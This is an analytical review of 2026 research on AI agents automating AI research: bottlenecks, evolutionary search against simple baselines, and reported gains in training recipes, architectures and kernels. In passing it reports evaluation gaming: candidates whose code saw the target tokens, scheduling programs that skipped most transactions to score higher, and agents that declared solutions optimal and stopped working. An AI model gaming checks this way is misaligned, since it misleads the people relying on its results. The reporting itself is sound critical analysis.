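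To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models, released in 2025 and 2026, that are 16 points apart. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive. If the earlier model gave no benefit, each point raised productivity by a factor of $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, or 9 percent. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

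The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate in the formula, with all else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. However, research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. The paper predicts that the benefit per point will keep increasing, so an average over the past two years may understate it.

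More capable agents add little research effort if every idea still needs an experiment that uses a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That shows how much AI companies rely on experiments, but not whether better researchers could manage with fewer. An earlier attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

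Prime Intellect's speedrun offers some evidence that a more capable model can partly replace compute. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the company gave each the same number of experiments instead of the same time, so the best models learned more from each experiment. A better model still needs GPUs, but it lowers $N$, which matters most when each evaluation takes a lot of compute.

Training compute could be a limit even if experiments are not. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5 times. They illustrate an extreme case with

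$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute. With $T=10$, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until $T$ grows as well.

They answer that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. If compute stopped growing, people or agents would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small training runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

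Another possible limit is that agents run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. In METR's speedrun test, agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. For comparison, each 1 percent gain in speed takes humans about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR calls the human figure very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model.

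The agent in Prime Intellect's longest run kept improving, but its daily progress fell by almost 90 percent after the first day. It cut 280 training steps from the baseline on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days. Extra compute stopped helping METR's agents, possibly because they started from a recipe that people had already optimized heavily, while Prime Intellect's agent started well behind the human record.

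Evaluation that takes little compute can also concentrate effort where there is little left to gain. If a kernel runs at half the chip's maximum speed, no search can make it more than twice as fast. If half of a model's training cost comes from a part that agents cannot improve, removing the other half would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which agents speed up some parts of AI development until the other parts limit overall progress.

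METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, says that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Better data could narrow the disagreement. The paper suggests asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be the main limit. A more reliable but expensive test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure what they achieve.

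## Whether evolution beats simpler search on the same budget

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is best-of-N sampling, which draws N independent solutions from a language model and keeps the best. It needs no archive or rule for choosing parents, and all the attempts can run at once. Evolutionary search is worth the added complexity only if it finds better solutions on the same budget.

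### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both methods the same language model, evaluator, starting program, budget and advice in the prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) showed the effect of this advice with ShinkaEvolve on the circle-packing problem. The system's usual prompt includes expert hints, such as placing circles at corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. If only one of two systems gets the hints, it can look like the better search method because of the advice.

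The methods being compared also need the same number of runs, because the best score rises with repetition. A method that reaches a record in one run out of ten has an 88 percent chance of reaching it at least once in 20 runs, while an equally good rival that runs once has a 10 percent chance. Researchers should report the spread of scores across runs as well as the best score.

The harder choice is the unit of the budget. Two methods that test the same number of candidates can differ greatly in model use, money or elapsed time, so researchers should measure the budget in whichever resource is scarce.

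### Evolution on two training problems

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution with best-of-N on a problem AI researchers themselves work on. In their system, a language model proposes an idea in plain English. The system then writes up to ten versions of the code change in parallel, repairs those that don't fit the existing code, and trains a model with the first one that fits.

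Si and colleagues set two problems. The pre-training problem came from the nanoGPT speedrun. The search had to lower the loss of a 124-million-parameter model after 25 minutes of training, and they then measured how long the winning recipe took to reach the speedrun's target loss of 3.28. In early trials, some candidates changed the model in ways that gave it access to the tokens it had to predict, so the final evaluator made the model predict one token at a time.

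The post-training problem was to improve the mathematical ability of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The starting program used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program's score was the highest validation accuracy the model reached within a fixed training time.

The search itself was short:

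1. Ask for a batch of new ideas (50 for post-training, 80 for pre-training) and run them.
2. For half of the next batch, show the model earlier ideas that beat the baseline and ask for variants that combine their strengths. For the other half, show it random earlier ideas and ask for something completely different.
3. Run the new batch, then repeat step 2, with a growing share of combinations.

Ten batches made 500 post-training ideas and 800 pre-training ideas for each of three language models, or 3,900 in total.

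| Problem | Baseline | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time to target | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training result came from a student on a Stanford course. The search beat it by 0.6 points, a lead small enough to be luck, since the search picked its winner from hundreds of candidates by the same validation score. The human pre-training result was the public speedrun record in December 2025. The search's best solution took nearly half the baseline's time off but was still more than nine times slower than the record.

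Si and colleagues compared evolution with best-of-N only on pre-training, with GPT-5, over the first three batches. Each method had a budget of 240 ideas. They started at about the same level, and evolution was clearly ahead from the second batch onwards. Measuring the budget in ideas is reasonable here, because each idea could use up to 3.3 GPU-hours, which probably cost far more than the longer prompts that evolution needs.

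Independent sampling alone produced part of the improvement. On post-training, the best of 50 independent ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.4 percent, which accounted for more than half of the total gain over the baseline. On pre-training, 50 independent ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the loss only from 3.255 to 3.237. Its full search reached 3.141 but used 16 times as many ideas.

Running more batches did not reliably improve the results. Sonnet found the 69.4 percent recipe in its third batch by removing two standard parts of GRPO and tuning the settings, and none of the remaining seven batches beat it. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Opus showed a clear trend of improvement.

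### Why reinforcement learning narrowed the ideas

Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring ideas more likely, instead of feeding results back through the prompt. Si and colleagues tried it on the same two problems with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, and gave zero to any idea whose code failed.

The average post-training accuracy rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds, but the best accuracy in each round showed no clear trend. On pre-training, the model increasingly repeated two simple ideas: swapping one kind of normalization for another and averaging the weights saved at different points in training. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. The model's reasoning also became shorter, perhaps because ideas with longer reasoning were more complex and failed more often.

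The average score can rise without helping the search. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.30, while an ambitious one scores 0 nine times in ten and 0.40 otherwise. The ambitious idea averages only 0.04, so the training steers the model towards the safe one. Yet a batch of 128 ambitious ideas would almost certainly include one that scores 0.40, and only the best result matters in a search for discoveries.

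Si and colleagues briefly tried to preserve variety by rewarding longer reasoning, penalizing similar ideas and adding earlier results to the prompt. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

Variety alone may not be enough to improve the best score. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) trained language models with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to a model's weights, then shifts them towards the versions that scored well. On circle packing, training raised the average score, but the best score was highest when they kept the noise but turned off the learning. On another mathematical problem, they kept the outputs varied by increasing the randomness of the model's word choices, and the best score still did not improve significantly.

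### Simple methods that build on earlier programs

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple methods, best-of-N and sequential conditioned sampling, against established systems. Sequential conditioned sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. The table counts the problems on which each simple method matched or beat the established system. AIDE is a program-search system built for machine-learning competitions.

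| Problems | Established system | Budget per problem | Best-of-N | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in mathematics | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 programming contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 | 6 |

Best-of-N lost on most of the machine-learning competitions and on five of the nine mathematical problems. Sequential sampling did better overall, but like evolutionary search it builds on earlier programs, so the results are stronger evidence against elaborate rules for choosing parents than against reusing earlier work. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per mathematical problem because of the cost, so individual wins there are weak evidence. The comparison was probably set up carefully, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and one of the system's developers helped with the runs.

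Gideoni and colleagues also had the systems design agent scaffolds for AIME questions. When they re-evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49 percent chance of beating best-of-N's. Both scaffolds did worse on the 2025 test questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

On one mathematical problem, the formulation mattered much more than the search method. The aim was to lower the existing bound of 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

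Beck and colleagues removed almost everything from evolutionary search except selection. Their method, Hill Sampling, is hill climbing with 64 or 512 separate edits per round. With the same number of model outputs and three runs per method, it did better on circle packing than repeatedly editing the original program. The methods did not differ significantly on a problem about sums and differences of sets. On a third problem, set by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Hill Sampling found the best single result. On that problem, the researchers also tried showing the model several good programs, adding deliberately different ones and keeping separate populations. None of these helped, and most lowered the score.

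This seems to contradict ShinkaEvolve's own tests, where hill climbing on circle packing soon levelled off. The number of attempts probably explains the difference. Beck and colleagues' best packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about 7,200 programs, whereas ShinkaEvolve's published run used 150. With hundreds of edits to the same parent, it is more likely that at least one contains two changes that only work together. An archive may still be useful when each evaluation is expensive, and Beck and colleagues say they were not trying to minimize the number of attempts.

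### Counting runs and tokens

Researchers can split a budget of 8,000 attempts into 40 runs of 200 attempts or 200 runs of 40. Oved and colleagues found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the best split depends on the method, the task and the size of the budget. On a task that involved scheduling work on servers that run language models, with a budget of about 800 attempts, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 attempts and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, so any single setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The ranking on the Heilbronn triangle problem changed with the number of runs, as it did on the cloud task. AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best score for every combination of runs and attempts, which researchers can calculate from logs they already have.

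Attempts also vary in how much computation they use. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted the tokens in 600 runs of three methods on five tasks. An evolutionary attempt used 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. For the same number of attempts, evolution therefore used roughly six times as many tokens as best-of-N.

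They then gave evolution and best-of-N the same number of tokens and divided evolution's best score by best-of-N's. A ratio of 1 means a tie, and each range covers the three methods.

| Task | Equal attempts | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
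| Scheduling language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution's lead was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve ranked second when the methods had equal attempts but last when they had equal tokens, because its prompts were the longest. The gap is within the margin of error, though.

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's margin is "often an accounting artifact", a stronger claim than these numbers support. Measuring the budget in tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, because sampling had nearly stopped improving and gained little from its extra attempts. Checking the programs led to a much larger correction. AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 when Oved and colleagues excluded programs that skipped most of the transactions.

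On circle packing, a 4 percent gap is large. It is about 0.1, while the published results of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve differ by about 0.0001. By that standard, best-of-N was far from the best packings.

Those results came from GPT-5 mini, and the choice of model mattered. Results were similar with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three, evolution's average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30. On the cloud task, where evolution had almost no lead with GPT-5 mini, the ratio with Gemini was 1.53 to 1.59.

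Tokens are an imperfect measure of budget too. Much of the extra token use in evolution comes from prompts, which providers usually charge less for than output, so an equal token budget can give evolution less money to spend. Token counts also leave out the cost of evaluation.

### Whether the benefit appears on long searches

Defenders of evolution can reply that these tests are too short or too easy. An archive uses early attempts on weaker programs, and the benefit should come later, when simple edits to the best program no longer help. The token comparison gives this some support. It stopped when the independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens in the evolutionary runs, and evolution was still improving at that point. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their ratios as lower bounds.

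*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer searches, of up to a billion tokens. On the circle-packing problem, four methods had almost identical scores by 5 million tokens, so longer runs could not separate them. Their scores did differ on harder tasks. In one CORAL run on a GPU program, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. After that improvement, the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98 percent of the final 1,500 sessions they did no work with tools.

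Zhang and colleagues designed their system, SLA, to prevent this by never letting an agent continue an old conversation. Ordinary software stores the candidates and results. An Advisor agent starts fresh each round, reads a summary of the evidence and assigns experiments to parallel Workers. Each Worker sees only its assignment, its current program and the feedback on its last trial. A Worker can keep improving a program that trails the overall best, which gives a new approach time to develop.

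The next table compares SLA with the best of three rivals (EvoX, CORAL and a multi-agent system called SwarmResearch) after a quarter of the budget and after all of it. The kernel task is the Anthropic one that CORAL was also tested on, and fewer cycles are better. The other four tasks are large software projects, where higher scores are better.

| Task | SLA, quarter | Best rival, quarter | SLA, end | Best rival, end |
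|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kernel (cycles) | 1,149 | 1,478 | 1,112 | 1,276 |
| XML parser in assembly | 18.8 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Git in Zig | 20.4 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Dart in Haskell | 15.4 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 38.6 |
| Lua compiler | 80.2 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 90.7 |

SLA trailed on all four software projects after 175 million tokens and led on all four after 700 million, so anyone who stopped the test early would have picked the wrong winner each time. The kernel result is the most reliable, because each method had three runs and SLA's worst run beat every rival's best. Each software score comes from a single run. On the Dart project, SLA scored 45 with its default of three Workers, but 18 with seven and 15 with one. Variation that large could easily reverse SLA's seven-point lead.

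These results are better evidence for long searches than for evolution in particular. EvoX, the closest of the four to a conventional evolutionary search, gained only about one or two points on three of the software projects over the last three-quarters of the budget. Zhang and colleagues did not include best-of-N or Hill Sampling either. A single model output could hardly rewrite Git in another language, so the fair simple baseline on such tasks would be an agent that works for a while and then restarts from scratch.

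Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured how much fresh starts are worth. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of $\Delta$ points means winning with probability $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. Suppose one side keeps the best of $n$ independent attempts and the other the best of $m$. The best attempt of all is equally likely to be any of the $n+m$, so the first side wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

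$$\Delta=400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}.$$

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the task or its scoring scale. An agent that gains less than that from ten times the tokens would do better to use them on new independent attempts.

Liu and colleagues ran four coding agents on 14 problems, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first, several agents improved at a rate above 400 points, but by the end every agent's rate, averaged over all the problems, had fallen below that. On a packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session, equivalent to winning 82 percent of the time, and 355 points higher than ten short sessions. On past programming contests, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the problems still had room for improvement.

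This finding comes from general coding agents in long conversations, not searches with an archive, so it is stronger evidence against long sessions than against long searches. It is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they let SLA's Workers read the full record of experiments and each other's programs. The change made the kernel result only 5 to 11 cycles worse over an extra 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles worse over one full run of a billion tokens.

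Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs, in which a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. A direct test would give Hill Sampling and a regularly restarted agent the same 700 million tokens as SLA on the software projects, with several runs each. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single run of that length can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars.

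## What these searches have found in AI research

Most gains so far are a few percent over strong existing work and come from techniques researchers already knew. The clearest practical use is at Google, which runs code found by AlphaEvolve in its data centres and in the training of its Gemini models. Elsewhere, the evidence comes mainly from public benchmarks, and developers usually measured their own systems' gains.

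### Recursive's training recipes

On 11 June 2026, Recursive published results on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Seconds to reach the target loss | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 GPU kernels (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The previous best on autoresearch came from autoresearch@home, a collaboration between several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive's recipe lowers the score by 2.8 percent. The company also reports that its recipe reaches the score of Karpathy's original overnight run roughly 1.3 times faster than the community's recipe does. Karpathy's score is an easier target than 0.9372, so the speed-up at the community's level could be different.

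The gain came from a combination of changes to the architecture, optimizer, attention mechanism, weight decay schedule and compiler settings, among others. One of the biggest improvements came from giving the model a richer memory for short stretches of text.

Autoresearch starts from a program that already contains many good choices, so Recursive also ran the search from a plain Transformer trained with AdamW. The score fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive cautions that this doesn't prove that the search rediscovered techniques independently, because the underlying language models may have learned many public techniques in training, including some that the community invented. A model trained before the community began its work would give a cleaner test.

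The result from the weak start was still 0.0235 worse than that from the good one. That gap is almost as large as Recursive's lead over the community, so the people who wrote the original program deserve some of the credit for the record.

Recursive's speedrun record made training 2.2 seconds, or 2.8 percent, faster, using a recipe that people had already worked on for two years. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors in the contest between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The average record therefore made training about 4.5 percent faster, so Recursive's gain was respectable but ordinary.

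Recursive ran these comparisons itself and released code from the runs. According to Loop Daily (2026), a news digest, Richard Socher says that the system, not the team, invented the code and ideas. Other people can check the scores by running the recipes, but to check Socher's claim they would also need a record of what the staff did during the search.

### Experimental care in Prime Intellect's runs

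Prime Intellect gives a better view of the research process, because it published the full traces of its agents. It ran 153 searches with 18 models on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, knowing only that a better method existed, while the best human recipe needs 2,600. The share of the gap that an agent closes with a recipe of $s$ steps is

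$$\frac{3290-s}{3290-2600}.$$

The table gives the best run for five of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

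Fable's large lead over Opus 5 is partly due to its run being three times as long. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, less than the 54 steps that typically separate two runs of the same model. Fable and GPT-5.5 were 224 steps apart at that point, a gap much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

The 81.7 percent figure combines results measured under two standards. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule is stricter than the public leaderboard's, and applying it added 40 steps to the baseline. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps under that rule, Fable would have closed 87 percent of the gap. The human result was also still awaiting acceptance on the leaderboard.

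None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes kept the learning rate high for longer, limited the size of weights and updates, averaged the weights near the end of training and rescaled the optimizer's updates more effectively. All of these resemble published techniques, and almost every model found them. The models differed mainly in how they ran their experiments.

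Grok 4.5 tried row normalization, a useful change, but lost it twice because of scaling bugs in its own code. Other weak models treated a crash as proof that an idea was bad, or discarded small gains that could have added up.

Kimi K3 was more careful with an optimizer called SOAP. Its first attempt ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the optimizer it was already using. To find the cause, K3 built a tiny optimization problem, which showed that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. K3 fixed the code and lowered the loss to 3.57, but rejected SOAP because this was still much worse than the existing optimizer's loss. Even this test doesn't rule out SOAP, which appears in some of the best recipes from Prime Intellect's earlier runs.

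The strongest models also retested old conclusions after the recipe changed. Opus 5 returned to an optimizer setting it had already tuned and set a new record. K3 deleted two mechanisms that had helped it set an earlier record, because a new form of normalization had made them useless. When Fable ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, like A and B in the invented example. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

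Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the stated figure, and these runs were more common among the top-scoring ones. This is consistent with careful experiments leading to better scores, though a stronger model might both measure the noise and score higher for other reasons. A direct test would be to have weaker models follow the stronger models' routine.

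Agents seem to have improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao 2025) found that the best reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. More recently, Intology's agents recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress in runs of about 2.7 days. The tasks and starting points differ, so comparing these results with Fable's 81.7 percent doesn't show how fast agents have improved.

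### Network designs from ASI-ARCH

The first version of the ASI-ARCH paper, from 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and described the system as a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. One early objection was that the designs all performed about equally well and that the apparent winners were probably lucky. In the current version, Xu and colleagues drop the title and the superintelligence claim and report repeat searches and a comparison with OpenEvolve.

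Their main evidence comes from five designs trained at 1.3 billion parameters. The table compares these with DeltaNet, the starting program, and Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Measure | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Five found designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on 14 tests | 51.04% | 51.38% | 51.11–52.01% |
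| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.00 | 16.66 | 15.77–16.65 |
| Tokens read per second from a prompt | 23,162 | 12,725 | 11,932–13,589 |
| Peak memory | 11.4 GB | 11.3 GB | 16.3–22.8 GB |

The best design beats DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points in average accuracy across 14 tests, which Xu and colleagues describe as nearly three times Mamba2's gain. That ratio is large mainly because Mamba2's gain is only 0.34 points. One of the tests has only 120 questions, so its sampling error is about 4.5 points, enough to move the average by 0.3 points. Gated DeltaNet has a lower perplexity than DeltaNet but scores 0.58 points below it on this average. Small differences in average accuracy are therefore a poor way to rank these designs.

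The perplexity results are harder to attribute to luck, because all five designs beat every human design in the comparison. At 340 million parameters, the successful designs also led by an average of 0.050 in training loss, far more than the speedrun's noise of about 0.0013 between seeds, although the set-ups differ.

However, the designs train more slowly than DeltaNet, need 42 to 99 percent more memory, and read a prompt at a little over half DeltaNet's speed. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the search found designs that learn more from the same text, but not that these designs are better on a fixed budget. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), which describes a later search for the same kind of design, matches budgets by the number of arithmetic operations. This is fairer, though designs that use the same number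 of operations can still run at different speeds.

A language model can get a very low loss if its code accidentally gives it access to the tokens it has to predict. To exclude such designs, Xu and colleagues discarded any whose loss fell more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's. At the 340-million-parameter stage, they also changed later tokens in a text and checked that the model's internal values for earlier tokens stayed the same.

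Two repeats of the ASI-ARCH search, using a newer language model, ran for 120 results each. Their best scores were 2.52 and 2.43, and they improved at a similar rate. This supports the claim that the search works more than once, but only on small models and as measured by ASI-ARCH's own score. A third of that score comes from a language model's opinion of qualities such as elegance and novelty.

The comparison of ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve used the same language model and 120 attempts for each system. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4 percent of attempts (about 45 designs) and OpenEvolve in 8.3 percent (about ten). ASI-ARCH's lowest loss was 4.10, against 4.35 for OpenEvolve and 4.39 for DeltaNet. Much of ASI-ARCH's advantage may come from checks and repairs that stop designs from failing, and so leave more to choose from, rather than from better ideas.

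A further claim is that the number of discoveries grows almost linearly with the number of experiments, with "no saturation in sight". The count includes every design that beats a fixed human baseline, so it would keep rising at the same rate even if new designs stopped improving. Linear growth therefore can't show that the search keeps making progress.

Xu and colleagues also had a system turn patterns from the 105 successful designs into rules and apply those rules to other kinds of network. The selected variants improved average accuracy by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. Of the three, GLA is the most closely related to DeltaNet, and the other two gains are small enough to be uncertain.

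People chose linear attention as the problem, DeltaNet as the starting point and the formula for the score, although the paper describes the process as running "without human intervention". They also condensed about 100 papers into roughly 150 notes for the system to consult. Xu and colleagues tested whether this step needs people by having GPT-5.5 find and summarize the papers instead. The search using its notes reached 2.55, compared with 2.52 for one using the human notes. That difference is smaller than the one between the two repeat searches, so GPT-5.5's notes appear to work about as well.

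### Training data and learning rules

*ASI-Evolve*, a successor to ASI-ARCH, applies a similar loop to other parts of model training. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) present it as the first system to make discoveries in data, architectures and learning algorithms. Its architecture scores are identical to ASI-ARCH's, so they are not new evidence. The large models trained on 100 billion tokens of text according to one paper and 15 billion according to the other. The smaller figure is probably right, because the ASI-ARCH settings (30,000 steps, with 256 texts of 2,048 tokens per step) come to 15.7 billion.

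For the data task, the system wrote rules for cleaning academic web text, such as removing leftover HTML and duplicates. Training a model on every version would have taken far too much compute, so a language model graded the cleaning by comparing 50 documents before and after. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. The cleaned text raised the average score over 18 benchmarks from 40.17 to 44.13. The model trained on DCLM, the best existing dataset in the comparison, scored 42.42.

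Four of the 18 benchmarks account for 88 percent of this gain: two medical tests, CommonsenseQA, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. All four are multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on the original text did little better than guessing. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score about 20 percent, that model scored 20.3 percent, and the model trained on the cleaned text scored 39.1 percent. Scores on the other 14 benchmarks rose by an average of about 0.6 points.

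Xu and colleagues attribute the largest gains to knowledge. The cleaned text may instead have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions, which would also be useful but a much smaller discovery. The jump on CommonsenseQA fits this explanation well, because cleaning academic text should not add much everyday knowledge. Testing the same facts with open questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

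The search for learning rules has an earlier and simpler example. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write loss functions for training a model on pairs of answers, where people prefer one answer to the other. GPT-4 saw how earlier functions had scored before it wrote the next. Let $x$ measure how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. The standard method, DPO, uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$. The best function found, DiscoPOP, mixes this with an exponential loss:

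$$\bigl(1-w\bigr)\log(1+e^{-x})+w\,e^{-x},\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}.$$

The rule behaves like DPO when $x$ is clearly negative, because $w$ is then close to 0, and like the exponential loss when $x$ is clearly positive. Both losses were already familiar, so the discovery is how the rule switches between them. DiscoPOP was competitive with existing losses on other tasks, but Lu and colleagues found that training could fail when they set the scale of $x$ very high or very low.

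ASI-Evolve searched for replacements for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Si and colleagues also used as a starting point. In 300 rounds of changes on a model with 4 billion parameters, it found ten algorithms that beat GRPO. Xu and colleagues then moved to a model with 14 billion parameters, where the best algorithm raised accuracy from 67.5 to 80.0 percent on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, and from 20.0 to 31.7 percent on the 2024 AIME. It gained 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 5.0 on OlympiadBench, which are larger tests.

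The first two gains are less impressive when converted to numbers of correct answers. The AMC scores are all consistent with a 40-problem test, on which 12.5 points is five more correct answers. On the 30-question AIME, 11.7 points is three and a half more. Xu and colleagues describe three of the algorithms as significantly better across all the areas they tested. Repeating the training with several seeds would make the comparison more convincing.

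One of the new algorithms changes how GRPO decides which answers to reinforce. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The new algorithm compares each answer with every other one. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ in a group of $n$, the basic form is

$$A_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\tanh(r_i-r_j).$$

The function $\tanh$ limits the influence of very large differences. But suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, as is common in mathematics. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer then gives $\pm\tanh(1)$, or about $\pm0.76$. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in the group are correct, each correct one gets $0.76\,(n-k)/(n-1)$. Subtracting the group average would give $(n-k)/n$. These differ only by a factor that doesn't depend on $k$, and the same holds for wrong answers.

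With right-or-wrong rewards, the comparison is therefore equivalent to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant. The algorithm makes other changes, such as randomly ignoring some of the most influential tokens, and those may account for more of its gain. Testing each change separately would show whether they do.

### GPU kernels and data-centre software

SOL-ExecBench, the third of Recursive's benchmarks, comes from Nvidia and compares each kernel with an estimate of the fastest speed the hardware allows, which would score 1.0. Recursive's gain closes

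$$\frac{0.754-0.699}{1-0.699}\approx18\%$$

of the distance between the previous best and that limit. An average over 235 kernels is less sensitive to a few lucky timings than a single result would be. A flaw in the evaluator could still affect many kernels at once, so independent checks are as important here as on KernelBench.

Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements were smaller, but Google put several of them to use. The one with the broadest effect was to the software that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine with free processors but no free memory can't take another job, so its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that reduces this waste by ranking the machines for each new job. Novikov and colleagues tested the function on simulations of past workloads before Google introduced it across its data centres. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of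 the company's computing resources.

Google preferred this function to one produced by deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read it and predict what it will do. Searching over programs has this practical advantage whatever method produces the candidates.

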